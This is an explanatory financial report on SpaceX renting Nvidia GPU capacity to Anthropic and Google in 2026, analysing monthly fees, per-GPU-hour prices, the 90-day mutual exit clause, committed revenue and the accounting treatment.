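# SpaceX's revenue from renting AI computing power to Anthropic and Google, and the 90-day exit clause

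## How SpaceX came to rent computing power to its AI rivals

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite-internet company, also develops artificial intelligence. Its Grok models compete with Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, but in 2026 both companies began paying SpaceX by the month to use AI chips in its data centers. By November 2026 the rentals had become one of SpaceX's main sources of income. Kitson (2026), in *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate*, called it paradoxical that Musk's AI businesses earn enormous sums by supporting companies they set out to beat. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, put the rentals at more than half of what SpaceX makes. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reported that the division that includes the rentals took in $7.6 billion in the third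 quarter and overtook the Starlink satellite business, but that sum also covers Grok and other products. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's spending with Musk's earlier public criticism of Claude.

### GPUs, compute leases and neoclouds

The chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first designed them to draw images on a screen, which requires many small calculations at once. Training an AI model requires the same kind of arithmetic on a far larger scale, and so does inference, which means running a finished model to produce answers for users. AI companies therefore buy GPUs by the tens or hundreds of thousands, mostly from Nvidia.

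The industry calls this processing capacity "compute." SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026) also includes in its definition the networking, storage and power systems that GPUs need to operate. Compute is scarce, according to Semafor's report on SpaceX's plans to sell shares, and Udinmwen reported that Musk has warned his engineers that wasting GPUs is a firing offense.

A compute lease gives a customer access to GPUs in the owner's data center. The customer pays a monthly fee and runs its own software on the machines remotely, while the owner manages the building, electricity and hardware. SpaceX formally calls such a contract a cloud services agreement. Anthropic keeps the rights to its content, models and data under its agreements with SpaceX, so hosting Claude gives SpaceX no claim to it.

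Companies whose main business is renting out GPUs for AI are called neoclouds. Older cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft, also sell storage, databases and a lot of other software. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* applied the term to SpaceX in August 2026, and according to The Information's *How SpaceX's AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm*, Musk embraced the business after some reluctance. The term describes only part of SpaceX, which also launches rockets, runs a satellite network and, unlike a typical neocloud, trains AI models that compete with those of its customers.

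### What SpaceX sells, and where it reports it

SpaceX divides its accounts into three segments. The figures below are for 2025, the last full year before the leases, and come from the amended prospectus that SpaceX filed on June 1, 2026.

| Segment | What it sells | Revenue, 2025 | Operating result, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | Launches on Falcon rockets and flights of the Dragon spacecraft, for companies and governments | $4.1 billion | Loss of $0.7 billion |
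| Connectivity | Starlink satellite internet, mobile coverage by satellite, and secure networks for government | $11.4 billion | Profit of $4.4 billion |
| AI | Grok subscriptions and developer access, and the social network X; compute leases from 2026 | $3.2 billion | Loss of $6.4 billion |

Starlink, with about 10.3 million subscribers by March 2026, was in effect paying for the rest of the company. The AI segment has had several names. SpaceX most recently renamed it Super Intelligence in its filing for the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026).

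Much of what outsiders know about the leases comes from two kinds of document. One is the prospectus, in which a company describes itself to investors before selling them shares. In the United States, the prospectus is part of a registration statement that the company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator. SpaceX filed its statement on Form S-1, which must include the company's accounts and the risks to its business. SpaceX listed delays to Starship, its largest rocket, as the first risk, according to Via Satellite's *SpaceX's IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company's Financials* (2026). A company can revise the statement before the SEC declares it effective. SpaceX's first public version is dated May 20, 2026, and its first amendment is dated June 1.

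A listed company files a quarterly report, Form 10-Q, after each of the first three quarters of its financial year. SpaceX reported its first quarterly results as a listed company on August 4, 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX stock falls 8% as first earnings beat is overshadowed* (2026). Investors can sue over a material misstatement in a prospectus or a 10-Q, which gives both more weight than an interview or a post on X. But a prospectus is also a sales document, and SpaceX's contains many superlatives about its own data centers.

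### From xAI to the first lease

The data centers began with xAI, a separate company that Musk founded in 2023. Musk had helped found OpenAI in 2015 and later left its board. By 2023, OpenAI's ChatGPT had set off a race to build large language models, and Google and Anthropic were already in it. xAI released its first model, Grok-1, in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared.

xAI started late and tried to use hardware to catch up. In 2024 it brought the first cluster of GPUs at Colossus, its flagship data center in Memphis, Tennessee, online in 122 days. SpaceX compares this with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data center on undeveloped land. The comparison somewhat overstates xAI's speed, because xAI built Colossus inside an existing factory shell. Still, the first cluster of Colossus II, a group of data centers in Memphis and in Southaven, Mississippi,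 took 91 days.

SpaceX measures the size of these sites by their "nameplate compute draw", in units of electric power. In the original prospectus, SpaceX gave the figure as zero for 2023, 0.3 gigawatts for 2024 and 0.8 gigawatts for 2025. By the end of March 2026 it had reached 1 gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

xAI acquired X, formerly Twitter, on March 28, 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI on February 2, 2026. Because these were deals between companies under common control, SpaceX restated its earlier accounts to include xAI and X. The restated accounts therefore include a 2025 figure for an AI segment that SpaceX did not own until 2026.

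SpaceX's main argument for the merger was that AI would need more electricity than could be supplied on Earth, and that a company with reusable rockets and a satellite factory could put solar-powered data centers into orbit, the first as early as 2028. Until then, it had acquired a gigawatt of computing capacity on the ground and a model developer with large losses.

Outside companies began using that capacity within months. In April 2026 SpaceX agreed to supply GPU capacity to Cursor, the maker of an AI coding tool. In May it signed cloud services agreements to provide Anthropic with capacity across Colossus and Colossus II for a monthly fee until May 2029.

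### Why there was capacity to spare

SpaceX explained in its May 20 prospectus that the structure of the Anthropic agreements "allows us to monetize unused compute capacity in our infrastructure", while leaving it free to take the capacity back for its own projects later. It also said it had enough capacity for its own AI models. SpaceX was training the next of these, Grok 5, at Colossus II at the time, so Anthropic was renting capacity at the same site where SpaceX was building a competitor to Claude.

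Twelve days later, SpaceX dropped the word "unused" in the amended version and wrote instead of monetizing "a portion of the compute capacity." The new wording commits the company to less, because it covers chips that SpaceX's researchers could have used as well as idle ones. SpaceX kept the assurance about its own models and added an explicit mention of both training and inference.

Other figures partly support the original wording. Nameplate compute draw more than tripled in the year to March 2026, but the AI segment's revenue was almost the same in the first quarter of 2026 ($818 million, according to SpaceX) as in the third quarter of 2025 ($813 million, according to EconoTimes). Paying demand for SpaceX's own AI products had evidently not kept up with construction. This evidence is indirect, because training a model uses many GPUs but brings in nothing until the model is on sale, and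 the segment's revenue includes X as well as Grok. Use of Grok was also rising, from about 89 million monthly users of its AI features in December 2025 to 117 million in March 2026.

Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* described the Anthropic deal as a way to earn money from idle chips, and as proof that the data centers had commercial value regardless of what happened to Grok.

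Leasing compute to rivals is hard to reconcile with SpaceX's argument elsewhere in the prospectus that leadership in AI will go to whoever can expand compute fastest, and that more compute means better models for complex tasks. A developer that believed this and was behind its rivals would presumably want to keep every GPU for its own models. SpaceX presents the leases as a second way to earn a return on the same investment, with the option of moving capacity back to Grok. It could hold both positions in May 2026 because it had just built a great deal of capacity very quickly and Anthropic wanted some immediately.

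### The Google lease and the stock market listing

SpaceX wrote in the June 1 amendment that it expected to sign more contracts like this. On June 5 it disclosed one with Google, which would pay a monthly fee from October 2026 through June 2029. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) noted that this was SpaceX's second such agreement with an AI competitor within weeks. Google agreed to rent Nvidia chips from SpaceX, which is unusual because Google is one of the world's largest cloud companies and designs its own AI chips.

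The SEC declared the registration statement effective on June 11, and the shares began trading on the Nasdaq the next day. The sale raised about $85.7 billion before expenses, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026), and was the largest initial public offering on record.

Both leases were therefore public before SpaceX's shares began trading on the exchange, although renting out compute was a small part of the future that SpaceX described to investors. In the amended prospectus, SpaceX estimated its total potential market at $28.5 trillion, including $26.5 trillion for AI. Most of the AI figure, $22.7 trillion, was for business software applications. AI infrastructure, the category that compute leases most naturally fit, accounted for $2.4 trillion. These are SpaceX's own very generous estimates of entire markets and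 do not forecast its sales, but they show that the company saw a larger opportunity in selling AI products.

### The purchase of Cursor

Cursor was the most expensive step in that direction. It is a tool for writing software with the help of AI models, made by Anysphere of San Francisco. In April 2026, SpaceX and Anysphere made a compute agreement under which SpaceX would provide GPU capacity and the two companies would work together on improving models, including Grok. They also made an option agreement that allowed SpaceX to buy Cursor outright for $60 billion in shares. If SpaceX gave up the option, it would owe Cursor a $1.5 billion termination fee and $8.5 billion in deferred fees for services.

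SpaceX exercised the option on June 16, four days after its shares began trading, according to Cursor's law firm, Kirkland & Ellis (*Kirkland Advises Cursor on $60 Billion Acquisition by SpaceX*, 2026). Fortune (2026) wrote that the aim was to give SpaceX a strong coding agent, a program that carries out programming tasks largely by itself. Anthropic already had Claude Code and Google had Jules, and OpenAI and Microsoft also had coding agents.

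SpaceX's own reasons had more to do with data. Programmers who use Cursor leave a detailed record of what they asked for, what the model wrote and how they corrected it. This record is valuable for training, partly because a computer can often check whether the resulting code works. SpaceX also expected coding to create steady demand for inference, and saw Cursor as a way to offer its models to working developers.

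SpaceX and Cursor expected the purchase to close in the third quarter of 2026. In October, Gerut listed the purchase, the compute leases and Grok among the causes of that quarter's rise in AI revenue. Cursor also gave SpaceX another use for its GPUs. When SpaceX exercised its option in June, Stockopedia's *SpaceX locks in $60 billion Cursor deal to close gap with rivals* reported that it was unclear whether the purchase would affect the leases, and that SpaceX could reclaim the rented capacity if Grok and Cursor needed it.

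## What Anthropic and Google pay, and what they get for it

By mid-June 2026, SpaceX had promised about 435,000 GPUs to Anthropic and Google. Those two leases would bring in $2.17 billion a month at full fees. Anthropic expanded its lease between May and October, and has agreed to pay more than that amount on its own. It expects its monthly fee to reach about $3.1 billion in December.

### How the Anthropic lease grew

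Anthropic announced the lease on May 6. It would have exclusive use of the original Colossus site, which it called Colossus 1, gaining more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and 300 megawatts of new capacity within the month. That was nearly a third of SpaceX's gigawatt. Ji's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* linked the deal to demand for Claude Code, whose users would get higher usage limits. Cape Fear Advisors, a newsletter that compares companies' filings, pointed out in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026) that the announcement contained no price, end date or exit terms.

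SpaceX disclosed the price two weeks later in its prospectus. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026, and the lease now also covered Colossus II. The passage, quoted in Willison (2026), didn't give the number of GPUs. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated June 3, lists about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs, along with CPUs (general-purpose processors that prepare data and coordinate the GPUs), high-speed networking and "exabyte-scale" storage (an exabyte is a million terabytes).

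So the number of chips had risen by almost half within a month. The additional 105,000 or so are presumably in Colossus II, since Anthropic had already rented all of Colossus 1.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the total value of these terms at nearly $45 billion. The lease has 35 months at the full fee of $1.25 billion, from July 2026 through May 2029, which come to $43.75 billion; a 36th would bring the total to exactly $45 billion. Anthropic's payments for the two reduced-fee months would add less than $2.5 billion, so the headline value of the June terms was at least $43.75 billion and less than $46.25 billion.

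In September, *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光，最高达845亿美元较此前披露翻倍* (龙) relayed a Reuters report on a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus. In the draft, Anthropic put its SpaceX agreements at up to $84.5 billion over terms running into 2029, nearly twice the total implied by SpaceX's spring figures.

About a month later, on October 26, Anthropic made its prospectus public in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and the ceiling had risen by another $36 billion. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reported a series of deals with SpaceX, made from May to October, for up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029. Either Anthropic signed for much more capacity in those weeks, or the draft was already out of date when Reuters saw it.

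Cape Fear Advisors quoted the October terms in more detail. Anthropic said it had "entered into and amended" several agreements with SpaceX's AI subsidiary since May. Together they will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. The amendments moved the first date on which either side can give notice from about August 2026 to early 2027.

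Anthropic had reason to want more computing power, because its revenue grew from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17.0 billion in the third, and running Claude for more customers takes more chips. But the October terms, as Cape Fear Advisors quoted them, don't include a GPU count. The fee is 2.48 times what it was in June, which could reflect more chips, newer chips, a higher price for the same chips, or some of each.

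### A possible double count

In September, SpaceX's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, told a Goldman Sachs conference that the company had closed another lease earlier that month, worth $1.11 billion a month from December 1. He did not name the customer, so the lease may or may not be with Anthropic or Google. The News International's *SpaceX landed its fourth billion-dollar AI customer* (2026) counted the customer as a new one, in addition to those SpaceX already had, including the start-up Reflection AI.

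The unnamed lease might already be included in Anthropic's fee. Anthropic also expects its last capacity to arrive in December, and it was still signing and amending agreements in the autumn. Its monthly fee has grown by $1.85 billion since June, enough to include the lease's $1.11 billion. But the matching dates and sizes could be a coincidence, and the description of a fourth customer suggests that the lease is separate. Adding the lease to Anthropic's $3.1 billion and Google's $920 million gives $5.13 billion a month, but that total might count the same chips twice.

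### The ramp, and what Anthropic paid in the autumn

A data center operator delivers several hundred thousand GPUs in batches, because it has to install them in racks, connect power, cooling and networking, and test them. The customer pays less until the last batch is running, and this period is called the ramp. Under the June terms, the ramp lasted only through May and June 2026, but Anthropic then ordered more, and under the October terms deliveries continue until December.

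The $3.1 billion is therefore the monthly rate at full delivery, which Anthropic did not owe in July or October. The corresponding annual total, $37 billion, could apply to 2027 at the earliest, if SpaceX delivers on time and both sides continue the lease.

Neither company has published the reduced fees, but SpaceX's accounts allow an estimate. SpaceX attributed 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue to one unnamed buyer, Customer B. Bloomberg identified the buyer as Anthropic, according to *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). SpaceX's revenue for the quarter was $14.575 billion, so Customer B accounted for about $5.03 billion, or $1.68 billion a month.

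That is a third more than the June fee and a little over half of the full rate, roughly as expected partway through a ramp. It is an average, so the fee may have been lower in July and higher in September. Revenue is also an accounting measure and may differ from the cash Anthropic paid in those months. The estimate depends on Bloomberg having correctly identified Customer B as Anthropic, because SpaceX has not named Anthropic in any filing since the final prospectus in June.

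The ramp also makes the $120.5 billion harder to interpret. If the amended lease still ended in May 2029, Anthropic would pay the full rate for 30 months from December 2026, a total of $93 billion. It would have to pay the other $27.5 billion in the seven months from May through November 2026, a period of reduced fees. That is $3.9 billion a month, well above the full rate.

The total is inconsistent with the old end date. The amended agreements may run longer. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that payments would reach $120.5 billion between late July and early December 2029, depending on what Anthropic pays during the ramp, and the third-quarter revenue suggests a date in the later part of that range. Alternatively, "up to" may mean that Anthropic might not spend the full amount, in which case the lease could still end in May 2029 with between $5.8 billion and $18.75 billion unspent. The wording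 allows both readings, so the headline value of the Anthropic lease is best treated as a maximum.

### Google's terms

Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029. In return it gets about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, along with CPUs, memory and other components, according to Reuters' *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO* (2026). Google paid a reduced fee, also undisclosed, during the ramp-up from June through September.

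The full fee applies for 33 months, which gives a headline value of about $30.4 billion, not counting the ramp payments. *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives the same figure.

The Next Web reported that Google called the lease bridge capacity to meet surging demand for Gemini Enterprise, its AI service for businesses. Thirty-three months is a long time to need temporary capacity while something permanent is prepared, but the description makes more sense given Google's right to leave early.

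The New York Times reported a lower fee for Google, about $800 million a month. The $120 million monthly difference is too large to be rounding and would come to almost $4 billion over 33 months.

Google could accept less capacity for a lower fee if SpaceX failed to deliver all the GPUs by the end of September, according to WinBuzzer's *Google Taps SpaceX for $920M Monthly AI Compute Deal* (2026). That term could explain the $800 million figure. If the fee fell in proportion to the number of chips, $800 million would pay for about 96,000 GPUs, 14,000 fewer than planned. But neither company has announced a shortfall or a change to the terms.

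Averaging does not quite explain the gap between the reported monthly fees of $920 million and $800 million either. Spreading the $30.4 billion over all 37 months from June 2026 gives about $820 million a month if Google paid nothing during the ramp-up, and any payment in that period would move the average further from $800 million. The gap remains unexplained. The $920 million figure is better for the contract as signed, because SpaceX stated it in a securities filing, but Google may now be paying a different amount.

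### The price per GPU-hour

The industry usually quotes rents per GPU-hour, the price of renting one chip for one hour. Both leases are easy to convert to this rate, since an average month has 730 hours (8,760 hours a year divided by 12).

| | Anthropic, June terms | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Full monthly fee | $1.25 billion | $920 million |
| GPUs | About 325,000 | About 110,000 |
| Fee per GPU per month | $3,846 | $8,364 |
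| Fee per GPU-hour | $5.27 | $11.46 |

On these figures, Google pays 2.2 times as much per chip as Anthropic agreed to pay in June. If Google pays $800 million for the full 110,000 GPUs, its price falls to $9.96 an hour, still nearly twice Anthropic's.

The result depends heavily on the number of chips. In late May, when only the fee and the earlier count of 220,000 GPUs were available, the same division would have given $7.78 an hour for Anthropic. The calculation also assumes that every GPU is available for every hour of the month. The customer owes the fee whether or not it uses the chips, so a customer that used them 80% of the time would in effect pay $6.59 per hour of use on Anthropic's terms and $14.32 on Google's.

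The difference is most likely due to the age of the chips. Nvidia sells several generations of GPU at once, and newer ones cost more and do more computation per hour. The H100, from the Hopper generation, went on sale in 2022. Chips from the next generation, Blackwell, began shipping in quantity around the end of 2024 and perform more than twice as many calculations per second as an H100. SpaceX's summary of the Anthropic lease gives the number of GPUs but not the model, and the same is true of the published accounts of Google's lease.

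The first cluster at Colossus, however, came online in 2024, too early to use Blackwell chips. Since Anthropic rents that whole site, a substantial part of its 325,000 GPUs must be older. If all of Google's GPUs are Blackwells, the two customers could be paying about the same per unit of computation. It is a guess that Google's are all Blackwells, but a difference of one chip generation is enough to explain a ratio of 2.2, even if both customers bargained equally hard.

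The fee also covers CPUs, storage, networking, electricity and maintenance, so dividing it by the number of GPUs overstates the rent for each GPU. The overstatement is larger for a customer that needs a lot of memory or storage per GPU. The published summaries do not break down the cost of these extras for either lease, so the calculation cannot exclude them.

The size and timing of its deal may also have helped Anthropic. It rented three times as many chips as Google and signed first, when SpaceX was weeks from its stock market listing and had no comparable contract to show investors. By June 5, SpaceX already had one large customer and could ask for more.

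The October terms don't give enough information to calculate an hourly price. $3.1 billion a month would rent about 806,000 GPUs at the June price, or about 371,000 at Google's price, which is only 46,000 more than Anthropic had in June. The actual number could be anywhere in that range, or outside it if the price is now lower than June's or higher than Google's.

### Comparing the leases with the market

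Market rents are hard to apply to the two leases for similar reasons. Providers quote a separate rent for each chip model, so the rent for an H100 is a poor benchmark for a contract that mixes chip generations, and a worse one for a contract with only Blackwells. Until SpaceX names the models, neither $5.27 nor $11.46 can fairly be called cheap or expensive.

A provider will also accept a lower hourly rent from a customer that is bound to pay for several years, because it can count on recovering the cost of the chips. The SpaceX leases run for about three years, but after the opening months either side can leave on 90 days' notice. A customer would expect to pay extra for the right to leave, but SpaceX has the same right and might have had to accept a smaller premium in exchange.

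In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took delivery of $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments. It wrote that this compute "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute" under its multi-year commitments, in a revised prospectus filed in early November and quoted in *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Anthropic did not give the size of the premium or name the supplier.

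The amount is almost the same as the $5.03 billion that SpaceX received from Customer B in the same three months. Cape Fear Advisors noted the match but did not conclude that the two sums are the same payment. They are very likely related, given Bloomberg's identification of Customer B, and a lease that either side can soon cancel fits the description of a short-term commitment. If they are the same payment, Anthropic pays SpaceX much more than it pays for comparable capacity elsewhere.

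Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose 77% from the second quarter to the third, to $9.9 billion, while its revenue rose 47%. It spent 58 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents, an increase it attributed to the short-term capacity.

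## How the 90-day exit works

The headline values of the two leases assume that both continue into 2029, but each lease has a clause that allows either side to end it on 90 days' notice.

Google's lease has the more precise dates. It began on June 5, 2026, and neither company may give notice during the non-cancelable period, which lasts through the end of the year. From January 1, 2027, either company can give notice on any day, and the lease ends 90 days later. During those 90 days, SpaceX must keep the GPUs available, and Google owes the full fee even if it has already moved its work to other machines. Notice on January 1 would end the lease on April 1, so Google's last payment would be for March. Each day Google waited beyond January 1 would cost it about $30 million more.

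The lease continues to its final month unless someone gives notice. Leaving appears to cost nothing beyond the fees for the 90 days. SpaceX told the SEC in a June letter, which Cape Fear Advisors quoted, that either party to the Anthropic agreements could terminate "without adverse contractual consequences".

SpaceX has the same right to exit as its customers, though press coverage tends to present the clause as a way out for the customer. Stanciuc, for example, wrote that Anthropic can exit from 2027. SpaceX could give notice perhaps because it wanted the GPUs for Grok or had found a customer willing to pay more. Anthropic would then have 90 days to move the work running on several hundred thousand chips. SpaceX took about that long to bring the first cluster of Colossus II online, so Anthropic would have to find chips that another company had already installed.

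### How the terms changed between May and October

SpaceX's May 20 prospectus did not mention a non-cancelable period for Anthropic. The passage Willison quoted says only that either party may terminate the agreements with 90 days' notice, and Bloomberg reported the clause the same way. Under that wording, either side could have given notice as soon as the agreements began. Cape Fear Advisors dates the signing to May 3, so the lease could have ended on August 1, after one month at the full fee.

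On May 28, Musk described the lease differently, writing on X that SpaceX had not promised to rent out Colossus for several years and that Anthropic had a "180 day lease with 90 day notice mutual cancellation thereafter." He added that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. *How long is Anthropic's lease with SpaceX?* (2026) reproduces the post, in which Musk also promised not to leave Anthropic hanging and to provide "a reasonable off-ramp." The published terms include no such promise beyond the 90 days.

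In a later post that appears in Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*, Musk explained that he had thought SpaceX might need the compute back at some point. He wrote that the lease might end, or the companies might renew it at a lower, equal or higher price. Stocktwits pointed out that this mattered to people deciding whether to buy SpaceX shares, because $15 billion a year for three years is worth far more than the same rate for a few months.

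SpaceX's final prospectus, dated June 12, added a three-month initial period before either party could give notice. At the earliest, a party could give notice in early August and the agreement could end around November 1.

In July, Cape Fear Advisors wrote that nothing on record had explained the difference between Musk's six months and the prospectus's three years. Both figures could be right if Musk was describing the shortest possible lease and the prospectus the longest. Three months followed by 90 days' notice comes to about 180 days, which is probably where his number came from. But his word "thereafter" doesn't fit this explanation. Taken literally, it means that notice could begin only after the 180 days, so the lease would have lasted until at least late January 2027.

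SpaceX later described the clause more generally. In its second-quarter report, published on August 4, it said that cloud services agreements usually allow either party to give 90 days' notice after an initial period of "a number of months." In its third-quarter report of October 22, it described the contracts as "typically three years and terminable by either party upon 90 days' notice." Reflection AI, which develops open models, has such a lease. According to Asianet Newsable, it pays $150 million a month from July 2026, and either side can give notice after three months. That period ended around October 1, so Reflection could already give notice.

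Anthropic wrote in its prospectus of October 26 that the non-cancelable periods now end "in January 2027 and March 2027 under the respective agreements," after which either party can cancel with 90 days' written notice. It didn't give the exact days. If the January period ends early in the month, that agreement could end at the beginning of April, and if the March period ends on March 31, that agreement could end no earlier than June 30.

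| Version of the Anthropic terms | First possible notice | Earliest end |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's prospectus, May 20 | On signing, May 3, 2026 | August 1, 2026 |
| Musk's post, May 28, taken literally | October 30, 2026 | January 28, 2027 |
| SpaceX's final prospectus, June 12 | About August 3, 2026 | About November 1, 2026 |
| Anthropic's prospectus, October 26: January agreement | Between early January and February 1, 2027 | Between early April and May 2, 2027 |
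| Anthropic's prospectus, October 26: March agreement | Between early March and April 1, 2027 | Between the end of May and June 30, 2027 |

Neither company has explained why they moved the first notice date. SpaceX may have wanted a guaranteed period of income from the capacity it was adding for Anthropic. Google's first notice date comes exactly three months after its full fee begins, and Anthropic's March date about three months after it expects the last of its chips. SpaceX may simply be asking each customer for roughly three months at the full rate before the customer can give notice.

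### Where the clause stood in early December 2026

Under these terms, none of Anthropic, Google or SpaceX could give ordinary notice in early December 2026. Google's date was less than a month away, and Anthropic's first date was between one and two months away.

The earliest date for giving notice is somewhat uncertain because SpaceX has not published the Anthropic contracts. Cape Fear Advisors treats the end of each non-cancelable period as the first date for notice, which is the more natural reading because nobody may cancel during the period. The summaries could conceivably allow a party to give notice during the period as long as the lease ended after it, which would bring every exit forward by up to 90 days.

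A report from late November is harder to reconcile with these dates. *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) says the research firm SemiAnalysis told clients that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, an older Nvidia chip, and that SpaceX was offering them to new tenants for early 2027. Ordinary notice could not free any chips before April. "Early 2027" may include April, or these chips may fall under a separate agreement with its own end date, as the word "renew" suggests. The companies could also have agreed to release the chips sooner, since the clause limits only what one side can do alone. SpaceX and Anthropic had already amended their agreements several times by October.

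Anthropic's executives reportedly told stock analysts in November that the leases would not continue past the middle of 2027. The report comes from the technology site Wccftech, as cited in 凤凰网's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商* (2026). Musk disputes that Anthropic intends to leave. The contract would allow that timing, since Anthropic could leave both agreements by June 30 if it gave notice promptly.

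### Google's delivery condition

Google also had an exit that SpaceX lacked. SpaceX had to deliver about 110,000 GPUs by September 30, 2026, and had one more month to catch up if it missed that date. If it was still short after that month, Google could either end the lease immediately or keep the chips it had received and pay proportionally less. On the day SpaceX disclosed the lease, Bloomberg reported Google's right to terminate, and GMT8 Press (2026) summarized the other terms.

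The condition protected Google because much of the capacity probably did not exist when it signed. Cape Fear Advisors argued in July that an owner with 110,000 GPUs already running would charge the full fee immediately rather than wait until October. Three months at the full fee would have been worth $2.76 billion. SpaceX was adding capacity quickly, reaching a total of 1.4 gigawatts by the end of June, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), up from 1 gigawatt at the end of March.

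SpaceX probably met the condition, at least in large part, but the evidence is indirect. The extra month ran out at the end of October, and Kowalski (2026) wrote in *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* on November 28 that Google was already paying $920 million a month. Musk's statement that Google wanted more capacity also makes a serious failure unlikely, although he has an interest in saying so.

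The absence of any announcement is weaker evidence than it seems, because SpaceX could have reduced Google's fee without announcing it. US companies normally report the signing, major amendment or termination of an important contract on Form 8-K within four business days, but SpaceX regards these leases as ordinary business that does not require such reports. Cape Fear Advisors counted ten 8-K reports from SpaceX between its final prospectus and the end of October. Only one concerned a new or amended material agreement, the purchase of Cursor, although SpaceX and Anthropic more than doubled the monthly fee at full delivery in roughly the same months.

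A partial shortfall is therefore still possible, but the only sign of one is the New York Times's lower figure for Google's fee. Even with a shortfall, Google could not give ordinary notice before January.

### How much revenue is committed

Committed revenue is the part of a lease's headline value that the customer would still owe if either side gave notice on the first permitted day. SpaceX can count on this money, but it will receive the rest only if both sides stay. Committed revenue here equals the monthly fee multiplied by the number of months from December 1, 2026, to the earliest exit date.

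Google can exit no earlier than April 1, 2027, so it is committed to paying for four months at $920 million a month, or about $3.7 billion.

Anthropic has two agreements and has not said how its $3.1 billion monthly fee is split between them. The exact end dates of the non-cancelable periods are also unknown. The table shows the result for three possible splits, with each period ending at either the start or the end of its month.

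| Division of the $3.1 billion monthly fee | Periods end at the start of the month | Periods end at the end of the month |
|---|---|---|
| All under the January agreement | $12.4 billion (4 months) | $15.5 billion (5 months) |
| Half under each agreement | $15.5 billion | $18.6 billion |
| All under the March agreement | $18.6 billion (6 months) | $21.7 billion (7 months) |

The top and bottom rows are limits, because each agreement must account for some of the fee. Anthropic's committed revenue is therefore between about $12 billion and $22 billion, and an even split would put it between $15.5 billion and $18.6 billion. These figures assume the full fee from December 1. December's payment would be lower if SpaceX was still delivering chips that month. If it were at the third quarter's average rate of $1.68 billion, the totals would fall by $1.4 billion.

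Together, the two customers had committed to between $16 billion and $25 billion. That is 11% to 17% of the headline total of about $151 billion, which combines Anthropic's maximum of $120.5 billion with Google's $30.4 billion. The headline total includes payments the customers had already made by December, which came to less than $15 billion. Without those payments, the committed share is still below a fifth.

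SpaceX will receive most of the uncommitted $126 billion or more if neither side gives notice and Anthropic spends its full amount. But SpaceX could lose that revenue without anyone breaching the contract or having to pay compensation.

Committed revenue was much smaller in the summer. In July, Cape Fear Advisors estimated it at about $3.8 billion for Anthropic and $5.5 billion for Google. The Anthropic figure is too low because it follows the May wording and counts only the 90 days of notice. The June prospectus describes a three-month initial period, under which Anthropic owed four months at the full fee, or $5 billion, plus its reduced payments for May and June. The autumn amendments still at least doubled SpaceX's committed revenue from Anthropic by raising the fee and postponing the exit.

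This protection shrinks by about $4 billion a month until notice becomes possible. After that, it stays at 90 days of fees as long as both leases continue and nobody gives notice, because the earliest possible end moves one day later each day. At full rates, 90 days of fees from the two customers together is about $12 billion. From the spring of 2027, this would be all the committed revenue left, even if the leases eventually ran into the second half of 2029.

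### How accountants treat a contract that either side can cancel

US accounting rules make nearly the same distinction. Under the revenue standard, ASC 606, a company records revenue as it provides the service, so SpaceX books the lease fees over the months in which its customers have the chips rather than recording the full headline value at once.

The exit clause does affect the remaining performance obligation, which is the value of signed contracts that the company has yet to fulfill. This figure covers only the period in which both sides have enforceable rights. If either party can leave without a substantial penalty, that period is the non-cancelable months plus the notice period, regardless of the contract's end date. If SpaceX properly ended the lease in 2027, Google could not sue for the use of its chips in 2028, and SpaceX could not sue for the fees. Accountants therefore leave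 the later months out of the figure and treat them as business that the two companies may still choose to do.

A large termination fee would make the accounting period longer. If Google had to pay a year's fees to leave, for example, it would have little practical freedom to do so. SpaceX's statement to the regulator about the lack of adverse consequences therefore also matters for the accounts.

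SpaceX's contracted cloud sales and its total order backlog are both too small to include the full value of the Anthropic and Google leases. In its second-quarter results, SpaceX (2026) reported that it had closed several cloud services agreements "resulting in $14.1 billion of contracted sales." The two leases alone had a headline value of at least $74 billion at the time, more than five times as much. SpaceX's entire order backlog, including rocket launches and government work, was $47.5 billion, according to XTB.

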